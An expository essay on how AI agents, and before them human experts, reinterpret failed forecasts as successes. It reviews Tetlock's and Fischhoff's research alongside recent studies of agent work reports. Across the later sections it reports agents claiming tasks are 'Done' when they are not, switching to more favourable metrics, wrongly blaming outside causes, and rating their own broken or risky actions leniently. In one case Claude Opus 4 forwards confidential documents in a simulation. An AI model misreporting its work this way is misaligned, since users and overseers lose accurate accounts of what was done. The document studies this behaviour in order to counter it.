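# Preventing AI systems from reinterpreting failed predictions as successes

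## What counts as reinterpreting a failed prediction

Reinterpreting a failed prediction means calling a missed prediction or failed plan a success by a standard that nobody set beforehand. People did this long before AI, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock has catalogued the defences that experts use when their forecasts fail. It has become a practical problem for AI because AI systems now make forecasts and carry out long plans, and the same system usually reports how they turned out.

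Such a system is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text how to produce more text, including computer code. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as write. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little to no human oversight. Most of the evidence on AI systems comes from agents' reports of their own work, usually in programming, where a test or a log can show what happened. Few studies examine models' own dated forecasts.

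### One prediction and four ways to rescue it

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its website. On Monday the agent writes that a new index "will make the search page much faster this week". An index is a lookup table that saves a database from scanning every record. The index goes live two days after the week ends, and the page's median load time falls from 800 to 780 milliseconds.

That is an improvement of 2.5%, which few visitors would notice. The agent plainly missed the deadline. Hardly anyone who read Monday's sentence would have taken "much" to mean 2.5%, though the word's meaning is arguable. The prediction failed, and the agent now has to write its report.

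An AI system can make a failed prediction look successful by exploiting a vague word such as "much". Suppose it predicted that a change would make a search page much faster, and the change saves only twenty milliseconds per search. The system can point out that, over a million searches a day, this saves more than five hours of waiting, and claim that the page is much faster. Nobody can refute this, because nobody settled beforehand how much "much" was. Similarly, the Delphic oracle told Croesus that he would destroy a mighty empire if he attacked the Persians, and the prophecy could be called correct even though the empire he destroyed was his own. The word "Done" in a coding agent's report can be just as vague. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result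 to a shared repository and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the pull request (a proposal to add code to a project) that the user wanted updated had not changed. The paper rightly classes this as an overstatement, since the user had asked for that particular pull request to be updated. If the request had been vaguer, "Done" would have been hard to fault.

The agent can also switch to another measure. For example, its report might lead with a 60% cut in the time taken by the database query behind the page. That may be true and worth knowing, but Monday's prediction was about the speed of the page. With enough measures to choose from, one will nearly always have improved. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation of agents on 100 research tasks, found a misaligned metric in 68.1% of analyses and a report of success that buried negative results in 78.1%.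 Those labels cover more than failed predictions, so neither figure measures how often agents reinterpret them, but both suggest that agents have plenty of opportunity to do so.

Blaming outside events for a failed prediction is sometimes correct. A surge in traffic may really have masked the gain, or another team's release may really have held up the launch. Measuring the page with and without the index under the same traffic would test the first excuse. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build software features in successive stages. In 367 stages, the agent's own last test failed. In 321 of those, the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there already, but in only 23 of the 321 had it first run the same test on the code it started from. Some of the excuses were presumably right, since the new behaviour still passed the researchers'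 hidden tests 45.2% of the time when the last self-test failed. An agent in an *ANTE* (2026) transcript gave a better version of the excuse, reporting that 13 tests fail without its change, all from network errors, and that the change had introduced no new failures.

Finally, the agent can misremember what it predicted. It might write, "As expected, the index brought a modest improvement early the following week," when Monday's prediction contained neither "modest" nor "the following week". Psychologists call the human version hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable, or one's old forecast more accurate, after learning what happened. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of biased passages in news, applies the term to any text that presents an outcome as having been obvious beforehand and understates the uncertainty at the time. *Hindcast* (2026) points out that a language model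 asked today who won the 2022 World Cup names Argentina with near-certainty, because its training data include articles from after the tournament. Asking a model later what it would have predicted is therefore almost worthless as evidence, so someone needs to have kept the original forecast.

### Reinterpretation and false reports

If the agent instead writes that the index went live on Thursday and that the median load time fell to 400 milliseconds, the report is false, but the agent hasn't reinterpreted anything.

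This is usually called an overclaim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) uses the word for a final response that asserts an action or level of completion contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context, such as a claim to have read a file it never opened. *Empty Commitments* (2026) gives a simpler example. Four models received requests for future actions, but they had no tools and weren't told they lacked them. In 8.7% of responses, they claimed something that had never happened ("Done! I've set a reminder").

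A reader can catch an overclaim by comparing the report with the transcript, the complete log of an agent's messages, tool calls and their results. Some claims also require checking the world outside the log. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A reinterpretation can pass both checks. Everything the search-page agent wrote about query times and traffic might be accurate, and the reader would also need Monday's prediction to see the problem.

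The distinction between the two is not always clear. If Monday's sentence is in the transcript, a wrong account of it is both a reinterpretation and a false statement about the record. Yang and colleagues also separate claims that the record contradicts from claims that merely go further than the record supports. One of their agents tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it "should start normally". That prediction was unsupported when the agent made it, and it failed when the user tried the plugin and it hung.

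Transcripts are long, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades or classifies another model's output, to read them. Wang and colleagues had three models label every stage independently and took the majority verdict. One of the researchers also labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers. On labels describing the agents' behaviour, the researcher and the majority agreed in 89.4% to 97.2% of cases. That agreement is good, but it depends on the evidence available to the judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task. A smoothly written reinterpretation could presumably mislead a judge just as it misleads a user.

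None of these definitions depends on motive. An expert might explain away a bad forecast out of pride or to protect a reputation. A model might produce the same sentence because its training rewarded cheerful reports, or because the original prediction was no longer in the text it was working from. These causes may need different fixes, but the sentence counts as a reinterpretation because of how the report relates to the prediction and the result, and an outsider can read all three. Smyth and colleagues' criterion for overclaims also requires no inference about intent.

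### Honest revision

Sometimes the standard ought to change. The median may turn out to be a poor measure of what visitors experience, or the logging may have been broken all week. A rule that forbade any change after the result would force people to keep scoring against a measure they knew to be bad. Three questions separate revision of this kind from reinterpretation:

- Did someone write the standard down before the result?
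- Would they have applied it had the result gone the other way?
- Does the report disclose the change?

If the standard for judging a prediction was written down before the result, and the report uses that standard, there is nothing to argue about. If the standard came later, whether it is fair mainly depends on whether it would also have been applied had the result gone the other way. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* quotes an example from the book. The physician Archie Cochrane was running a trial that compared home care with hospital cardiac units, over the objections of some cardiologists. Partway through, he told them that the cardiac units were doing slightly better, by a margin that was not statistically significant. They called him unethical and demanded that he stop the trial at once. Cochrane then revealed that he had reversed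 the results and home care was slightly ahead, and the cardiologists fell silent. They had treated a small, uncertain difference as a reason to stop the trial only when it favoured their side.

Cochrane needed a workaround because nobody can run the same meeting twice. A researcher can come close to this with a language model by giving it two copies of the search-page log, one with the real numbers and one in which the median fell to 400 milliseconds but the query time did not change, and comparing the reports. If each report leads with whichever number improved, the model chose its standard for success based on the results.

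Disclosure lets readers account for a change made after results were seen. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) pre-registered four runs of an autonomous research system, recording the plan before the results existed. After seeing three of the later results, Fujimura amended the plan to include an earlier pilot run, and the paper reports this as a deviation. The amendment came too late to count as a standard set in advance, and readers cannot be sure that Fujimura would have made it if those results had been different. But they know exactly what changed and can leave the pilot out.

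Agents can also revise their claims honestly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents started with marketable claims and then, to the researchers' surprise, dropped them in favour of negative results. The paper's two case studies are too few to show how common this is.

A failed prediction still counts as failed after an honest revision. For the search page, the agent could write that the median fell by 2.5% and the index shipped two days late, so Monday's prediction failed. It could then add that query time fell by 60%, noting that it picked this measure after seeing the results.

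### Putting a number on a prediction

A probability forecast attaches a number to an event: an 80% chance, say, that the page will meet some stated target by Friday. (Monday's sentence would need rewriting before anyone could score it like this.) The standard grade is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and 80% on an event that does not happen costs 0.64:

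$$(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64 \qquad\qquad (0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$$

The right-hand figure is the penalty if the event happens. A forecaster provably gets its best expected score by stating its true belief. But the formula takes the outcome as given, so a forecaster that can relabel its own miss as a hit can cut its penalty from 0.64 to 0.04 without forecasting any better. This is a strong reason to have someone else decide whether the event happened.

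Researchers also look at two properties of a whole series of forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from those that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. For example, an agent that gives itself a 70% chance before every task and completes 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a user decide which tasks to check.

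### Why it matters

Users often see only the final message, and an agent that picks up the work later may have nothing else to go on. Yang and colleagues note that developers increasingly hand over a task and come back to a report. They examined 435 work reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) labelled 2,157 final reports from steps that agents had failed. In 52% of these steps, the agent described the step as complete and mentioned no gaps. In another 26%, it named specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, which is unhelpful but at least lets the user know what is unfinished. In the search-page case, a manager who reads "much faster, as promised" might cancel an order for better servers.

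Reinterpretation also harms the forecaster, which cannot learn from a miss it never records. An AI system learns either from notes that a later session reads or from further training, and reinterpretation can corrupt both. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits stated success without checking it rewards the report instead of the work, and that training on such feedback may reinforce the behaviour.

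Tests by Wang and colleagues suggest how an unrecorded failure affects later work. Each stage built on the agent's own earlier code, and nobody told the agent when a stage had failed. After a passed stage, agents passed 70.2% of the tests of the next stage's new behaviour, and after a failed stage only 22.6%. Hard tasks could explain some of that gap, since they cause failures both early and late, but a gap remains (72.6% against 29.0%) between agents working on the same stage of the same task. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. In the 50 stages where it did, it repaired the error in 34. Agents that didn't notice an error were not reinterpreting it as a success, but an agent that does reinterpret one has no more reason than they did to go back and check.

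## How human experts explain their failed forecasts

In a 1998 study, Philip Tetlock recontacted 38 experts on the Soviet Union, 26 on South Africa and 29 on Canada after their five-year political forecasts had come due, and asked how they interpreted the results. Some forecasts were badly wrong. In 1988, several Soviet specialists expected the Communist Party to grow more authoritarian over the next five years, but the Soviet Union had ceased to exist by the end of 1991. Some South Africa specialists expected white minority rule to continue or become harsher, but it soon ended.

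At the second interview, Tetlock reminded the experts of their original forecasts, so they couldn't misremember them as more accurate. The experts then rated their agreement with various arguments on a nine-point scale. This let Tetlock compare experts whose forecasts had failed with experts on the same country whose forecasts had been right.

### Four ways to defend a failed forecast

Tetlock's term for an argument that protects a forecaster's view of the world from a failed forecast is a belief-system defence. These are the average ratings for four of them:

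| Defence | What the expert argues | Wrong forecasters | Right forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions changed | Something the forecast took for granted stopped being true | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| It almost happened (Soviet specialists) | A small difference in events would have made the forecast correct | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Only the timing was off | The event is still on its way | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Forecasting proves little | Politics is too unpredictable for a miss to count | 7.2 | 4.2 |

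The appeal to changed conditions has some logic. "If the economy keeps stagnating, the party will crack down" is a forecast only about continued stagnation, so it goes untested if the economy recovers. But an expert who left the condition unstated in 1988 can choose one years later, and something will usually have changed.

Experts who said their forecast almost came true could often point to a real event. Soviet specialists who had expected a more authoritarian Communist Party cited the coup of August 1991, in which hardliners briefly detained Mikhail Gorbachev, and argued that their forecast would have come true if the coup had succeeded. South Africa specialists who had expected white rule to last tended to credit two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, without whom it could easily have lasted. Canada was the exception to the gap between wrong and right forecasters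 in how readily they called an outcome close. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, 49.4% of voters chose sovereignty, so even experts who had correctly expected Canada to stay together had good reason to call it close.

The gap was smallest for timing. Quebec could still secede one day, so an expert who forecast that it would can keep saying the forecast was just early, unless it included a deadline. The search-page agent could fairly say that its index did ship, but it would still have missed its own deadline.

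The experts whose forecasts were wrong agreed most strongly that forecasting proves little, even though they had been willing to make five-year forecasts. If politics is too unpredictable for a wrong forecast to count against an expert, a correct one shouldn't count in the expert's favour either, so the experts who were right should have agreed just as strongly. They agreed less, with an average of 4.2.

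Afterwards, the wrong forecasters rated their confidence in their own understanding at 6.5, and the right forecasters rated theirs at 6.8. Being wrong about the fate of a superpower seems to have lowered experts' confidence very little. Tetlock reported in a 1999 follow-up paper that mistaken experts who relied heavily on the defences tended to stay confident, while those who did not became less confident. That fits the idea that the defences protect the belief, although the experts who were most confident to begin with also used the defences most.

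### Were the defences justified?

Tetlock warned against dismissing all these defences as excuses. Any of them could be correct in a given case. The 1991 coup might really have succeeded, and a theory that gave hardliners a good chance of taking over shouldn't lose much credit just because they bungled it.

The forecasters who had been right answered the same question, which allows a comparison. Whether the 1991 Moscow coup almost succeeded doesn't depend on what anyone forecast in 1988, so the gap of nearly three points between the two groups needs explaining. The forecasters who had been wrong may have been protecting themselves. But those who had been right also had a motive, since admitting that the coup nearly worked would mean admitting they had been lucky, so their 4.1 may be too low. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, because the experts weren't randomly assigned to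 their forecasts. Someone who thought in 1988 that the hardliners were strong would probably have thought in 1991 that the coup nearly succeeded, even without a forecast to defend.

Tetlock's surveys about older history make the innocent explanation harder to accept in full. Some of the experts believed that states reliably band together against any power that threatens to dominate, which would make Hitler's defeat close to inevitable. These experts were more sceptical than others when Tetlock presented near misses, such as the suggestion that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept bombing airfields and radar stations. Experts tended to accept "it almost happened" when it supported their beliefs and to reject it when it threatened them. Both habits were strongest in people with a high need for closure, meaning a liking for quick, settled answers. Even so, a person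 whose theory was true would also be right to doubt the counterexamples, and Tetlock's data cannot show which experts were closer to the truth.

The 1998 study does establish that reminding experts of their original forecasts isn't enough, since these experts had their old forecasts in front of them and still defended themselves at length.

### Remembering a forecast after the result

Most forecasters get no reminder of what they predicted, so they have to rely on memory, and knowing the result changes what they remember. This is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the three classic experiments on it in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

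In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence saying which outcome had happened. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, and only one of the four was true.

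Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also raised students' estimates. The average chance given to a Gurkha victory was 21.3% without an ending and 38.4% among students who believed it had happened, and estimates for the two kinds of stalemate rose by about 15 points each. Fischhoff ran 24 such comparisons across several events and groups of students. In every one, the students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher chance than those who read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

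The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they considered relevant. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among students who thought the Gurkhas had won. Anyone explaining a failed forecast faces the same temptation to treat the evidence that pointed to the actual result as the evidence that mattered all along.

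It is reasonable to raise an estimate of an outcome's likelihood somewhat after learning that it happened. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn holding an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red draws and two blue ones, blue seems as likely as red on the next draw. If the next ball is blue, the estimate for blue should go up. Similarly, a student who learns who won a war also learns something about the two armies.

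This defence doesn't cover Fischhoff's second experiment, which asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know, which is not significantly less than the original 10.8. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Knowing the supposed result raised those guesses by 8.7 points. The students could not set the information aside, and they assumed that the outcome they now found likely would have seemed likely to others beforehand.

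Replications of Fischhoff's 1975 study have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, concluded from a pre-registered attempt that the original has low replicability, and a 2024 attempt by Pinto found no significant difference either. The bias itself has much broader support, though its size in any one setting is much less certain. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers on it, in fields from medicine to labour disputes.

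In the experiment most relevant to failed forecasts, people recalled their own predictions. Fischhoff and Beyth asked students in Israel about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. For each trip, the students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. The researchers didn't tell them that their memory would be tested. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers asked the same students to reproduce their original numbers, and then to say which events they believed had happened.

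For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could be chance. The sample is not ideal, because many students were missing from class the second time and the researchers reached some of them by post. The urn argument does not apply here, though, because new information can change what a person should believe about Nixon's trip but not the number that person wrote down in February.

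Because of these errors, the students forgot most of the times they had been surprised. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally called impossible had occurred, along with 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But going by the forecasts they remembered making, almost nothing they had thought unlikely had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth explain how this interferes with learning. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance, is caught unprepared when it happens, and remembers having said 50%. They may conclude that they more or less saw it coming and should act sooner next time, when the real lesson is that events they rate at 30% happen fairly often and they should prepare for them.

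Hindsight bias doesn't require pride, since Fischhoff's students showed it when judging a war in Nepal in which they had no stake. Fischhoff favors the explanation that people fit an outcome into what they already know as soon as they hear it, and afterwards can't recover how things looked before. In other settings self-esteem does play a part, and it can strengthen or weaken the bias. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of something that went wrong claim it was unforeseeable, which spares them blame, while bystanders claim they saw it coming. The claim that a failure was unforeseeable resembles the claim by Tetlock's experts that forecasting proves little.

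Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. An early review linked expertise to less of the bias, but a later one with more studies and a tighter definition of expertise found no relation. Asking people to explain how a different outcome could have come about does help. Physicians who learned the correct diagnosis and then gave a reason for each of several competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. The method works best with two or three alternatives. People who struggle to think of ten tend to decide that the actual outcome was inevitable.

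### Failed prophecies

The most famous account of people reinterpreting a failed prediction now looks unreliable. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago woman who believed she received messages from other planets. The messages foretold a flood before dawn on 21 December 1954 and a flying saucer that would rescue the believers. Neither arrived. Shortly before five that morning, Martin produced a new message, which said that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. According to the book, believers who had shunned publicity then began calling newspapers. Festinger explained this as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the facts. He argued that the believers eased this discomfort by finding a new meaning for the prophecy and recruiting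 others.

Critics had long pointed out that the researchers joined the group under false pretences and that observers sometimes made up almost a third of its members. In 2025, Thomas Kelly used archival material to argue in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. He also accused them of fabricating psychic messages and interfering in a child welfare investigation. Even without Kelly's allegations, the study covered only one group, and the researchers helped shape what they had come to observe. The case should carry little weight as evidence of how people usually respond to a failed prediction.

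A recent study from Japan is a better guide, though its effects are small. A comic-book artist's dream had started a rumour that disaster would strike the country on 5 July 2025. Sakakibara and Ozono (2026), in *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, surveyed 318 people two days before the date and again five days after it. Before the date, their average belief in the prophecy was 2.18 on a seven-point scale. When asked afterwards what they had believed on 3 July, the same people gave an average of 1.89. They also remembered less anxiety and less stockpiling than they had reported at the time. The study had no comparison group that didn't know the outcome, so part of the drop may come simply from asking twice, but its direction is consistent with hindsight bias.

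The researchers also asked, before and after the deadline, what would count as the prophecy coming true. People with relatively strong belief beforehand became slightly more generous about the date, which is the timing defence again. The shift was 0.16 of a step on a five-step scale that ran from the day itself to within a few years. They made no similar change to the number of casualties or the location they would require. Sakakibara and Ozono suggest that these had probably been vague from the start, so nobody needed to change them. However, only five of the 318 people had rated their belief at 5 or higher, and committed believers might behave quite differently.

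### What carries over to AI

None of this research involved AI. Tetlock's experts had reputations to protect, and by the time the students tried to recall their Nixon forecasts, the news had altered their memories. A language model may have no reputation to protect, and its memory may not shift in this way, since its old forecast is either in its context word for word or missing.

Models might still behave in similar ways, for two reasons. They learn from human writing, which includes many explanations by pundits and executives of why they weren't really wrong. And developers train them partly on human approval, which may reward cheerful reports. Both reasons are plausible, but the similarity remains a hypothesis until someone checks whether models actually do this.

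A model that has only learned how people talk about failed forecasts should defend a stranger's forecast about as readily as its own, while a model that has learned to please its reader should defend the reader's forecast most readily. Researchers could test which explanation fits better by keeping the forecast and the result fixed and changing only who is said to have made the forecast.

Hindsight bias is easier to test. Fischhoff's first design compares a group that knows the outcome with one that doesn't, so researchers can give the outcome to one copy of a model and withhold it from another. The design doesn't require subjects to have a memory of an earlier forecast or a reputation to protect. The defences in Tetlock's study need a different test, because his experts used them with an accurate record of their forecasts at hand. Giving a model an exact copy of its old prediction would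 stop it from misremembering what it said, but it could still argue that the prediction had almost come true.

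## Experiments in which a model is told the outcome

An experiment from October 2026 comes fairly close to Tetlock's second round of interviews, though no experiment with AI quite matches it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six language models three short answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", written by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and say how confident they were. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked what had led it to its guesses.

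The models almost never made excuses. Lee searched the 603 explanations for phrases that blamed the text or the setup, or defended the original reasoning, and found them in only 4. The models could reasonably have blamed the texts, because Lee had picked them for being misleading. For example, the 17-year-old wrote formal, hedged prose about happiness as a concept, while the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets.

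DeepSeek V4's explanations were especially self-critical. A word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" appeared in 68 of the 114, and in the passages Lee read, it described the model's own reasoning. The model also opened 108 of the explanations by thanking the user. Yet when it saw the three answers with no information about their source, it matched only 23% correctly, the lowest share of the six models and no better than guessing. Its average confidence was 88%, the highest of the six.

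Lee concludes that a model's skill at diagnosing its mistakes reveals little about the quality of its judgement. That seems right, though a model that is often wrong has more mistakes to diagnose. GPT-4o was wrong nearly as often (25% correct) but used such a word in only 2 of 114 explanations, so how much a model criticises itself may depend more on its writing style than on its accuracy. The study can't show whether admitting a mistake improves the next guess, because every session started from scratch. Lee suggests testing this by repeating the task in the same conversation after the model is told the outcome.

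The study used only three texts on one topic. A keyword search misses excuses phrased in other words, and a match on "stereotype" doesn't show whether the model was referring to its own thinking. The 603 explanations also include many from sessions with nothing to excuse. The model got all three answers right in 83 of the 219 sessions with no information about the source.

More importantly, the models were guessing facts about authors rather than forecasting events. A writer is either 17 or not, so the models could not defend a wrong guess by reinterpreting a vague word or extending a deadline. Lee also asked them to explain their guesses, not to judge whether the guesses had succeeded. The result is decent evidence that models seldom dispute the correct answer when they are given it, but most failed plans have no answer key to check against.

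### When the cause of a failure is unclear

Models attribute their failures to outside causes more often when such causes are plausible. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks in which either the agent or something outside it could plausibly be at fault. A timeout, for example, might come from a slow server or from a badly chosen setting. Several models then judged every record twice, once under instructions to act as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. Each time, they had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

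In half of the records, 100 in all, an agent worked with another agent. GPT-5.1 blamed an external cause in 55 of these when it played the agent that had failed and in 35 when it played the reviewer. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the numbers were 61 and 38. In the other half, the agent worked for a human user, and GPT-5.1 blamed an external cause only 5 times as the agent and once as the reviewer. It seems to have blamed another agent much more readily than a user. This would be expected if training on human approval teaches models to avoid blaming the reader, but the two sets of records also described different kinds of failure.

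The failures were fictional and had no correct explanation, so no one could tell from these numbers which answers were excuses. The researchers ran a second test in which they knew the cause. A model had to answer questions using documents retrieved by a search step. A wrong answer counted as an external failure if the documents lacked the necessary evidence, and as a reasoning failure if they contained it. In 14.7% of cases on financial questions, QwQ-32B blamed the documents when cast as the agent but blamed the reasoning when cast as the reviewer. A smaller model did so in only 5.4% of cases after the researchers trained it to state its first reaction, check that against the evidence and then decide. It also identified the true cause more often (71.2% against 54.9%), so the training didn't simply teach it to accept blame.

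### Older tests of hindsight and self-serving bias

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues had already looked for these biases in earlier models. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), they tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 30,000 short scenarios about managers' decisions. The models are long out of date, but the test designs are still worth knowing. Each test has two versions that differ in one detail. A score between −1 and 1 measures how far that detail shifts the model's answer, and is positive when the shift is in the direction of the human bias. Random answers average about zero.

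In the hindsight test, a model is given a description of a quantity that independent evaluators have tried to estimate, and is asked to assess their estimate. One version also includes the true value, which the evaluators didn't know. The model counts as biased if seeing the true value moves its answer towards that value. The test resembles Fischhoff's third experiment, in which students guessed the answers of people who had not heard the outcome.

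All 20 models showed the bias, with scores from 0.12 to 0.53 and an average of 0.33. Measured from the true value, a score of 0.33 is what a model gets if its answer is 30 percentage points away in one version and 20 points away in the other:

$$\frac{30 - 20}{30} \approx 0.33$$

Some of that shift may be reasonable. Competent evaluators' estimates tend to be close to the true value, so the true value is evidence about what they estimated. The test doesn't separate this inference from a failure to ignore the outcome, so the scores probably overstate the bias.

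In the test for self-serving bias, a model reads that it has succeeded or failed at a task, then rates how far internal factors, such as its own ability, explain the result. A self-serving model attributes its successes to itself and its failures to circumstances. GPT-4o scored 0.59, roughly what it would get by rating internal factors at 5 out of 7 after a success and 2 after a failure. The gap is large, but the model had not done the task. Also, a person who is usually good at something might be right to attribute a rare failure to circumstances.

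A third test presents evidence that an earlier decision was wrong and attributes the decision either to the model or to someone else. GPT-4o scored 0.12, meaning it was only slightly more inclined to stick with the decision when told the decision was its own. Defending a past decision and explaining a past failure may be separate habits.

Lee's models rarely attributed failure to anything but themselves, while GPT-4o in the 2024 test attributed it mostly to circumstances. Newer training can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o was also one of Lee's six models, and none of its 114 explanations there contained an external excuse. The format of the question probably matters a great deal. A seven-point scale encourages the model to divide the blame, while a request to explain a wrong guess more or less implies that the model is at fault.

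### Models judging their own output

Telling a model that a piece of work is its own may be a poor way to test for favouritism. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models judge their own work more leniently mainly when it appears in the conversation as something they have just written.

In the clearest experiment, models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. A model rated its fix either in the same response or in its next turn. For comparison, the researchers put the same fix into a user's message in a new conversation. The software's own tests then showed which fixes worked.

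When the model rated its fixes in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix had a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its fix in the next turn and to 89% when it did so in the same response. Most of the drop came from broken fixes, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones. If all the ratings had risen slightly and equally, the model could still have ranked the fixes correctly.

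Some of the differences were extreme. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 forwarded confidential documents to outsiders. It sometimes rated this action 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 out of 10 when the action appeared as its own. Shifts toward harsher ratings also occurred but were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

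By contrast, stating who wrote the work had little effect. For a given model, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt credited the work to that model, another model or nobody. The test suggested earlier, which keeps a forecast and its result fixed and changes only who is said to have made the forecast, might therefore reveal nothing if it relies on a label such as "you predicted this". Researchers should also place the forecast in the model's own earlier turn. Instructions did shift the blame in the experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues, but they gave the model a role in an ambiguous case, which is a stronger influence than a label.

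Khullar and colleagues did not tell the models whether the fixes had worked. Their experiment therefore shows leniency when the result is unknown, and a model might behave differently when it can see the result. The finding is still a good reason not to let a model decide whether its own predictions came true, at least where that takes judgement. If the search-page agent must decide whether a 2.5% improvement counts as "much faster", it will do so in the same conversation where it made the promise. The experiments used short, simple exchanges, so the size of the effect after a week of work is unknown.

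### Telling a model to forget the outcome

A user who suspects that hindsight is influencing a model's answer might tell it to ignore what happened and say what it would have predicted. Forecasting researchers have tried a similar instruction because it would let them test new models on past events without waiting for future events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works.

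Researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events. Of these, 201 were settled before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The other 276 were settled after every model's training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. A model that could follow this instruction should do about equally well on both sets if the questions were equally hard.

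The models did much better on the questions whose answers they had probably seen than on the other set. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but just 33% for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suspect that knowledge of elections and wars is harder to suppress because they get so much coverage.

Asking for written reasoning did not solve the problem. A model judge checked this reasoning for any mention of events after the cutoff, and agreed with human annotators on 94% of a sample of 36. This table shows the results for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering:

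| After the instruction to forget | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap in Brier score, direct answers | 0.064 | 0.086 |
| Remaining gap in Brier score, with written reasoning | 0.067 | 0.097 |
| Written reasoning with no mention of later events | 98.2% | 98.8% |

For comparison, a forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The reasoning models wrote slightly cleaner explanations but had larger gaps, so a clean explanation is not evidence that a model has ignored the outcome.

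A single answer rarely gives the model away. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10% to 20% as a rough starting point, and answered 4%. A careful forecaster could have said the same at the time. The leak shows up only over many questions, when the model is right more often than its reasoning can justify. (Some cases are more obvious. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited ratifications that it was supposed not to know about.)

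The later questions may have been harder, so the researchers looked at the forecasts that people on Metaculus made in the first two weeks after each question opened. Their Brier scores were nearly the same for both sets, at 0.232 and 0.243. This doesn't fully rule out that the later questions were harder for the model. A model pretending that it is January 2023 has to look much further ahead to answer a question about 2025 than one about 2023, while the people on Metaculus forecast each question when it was new.

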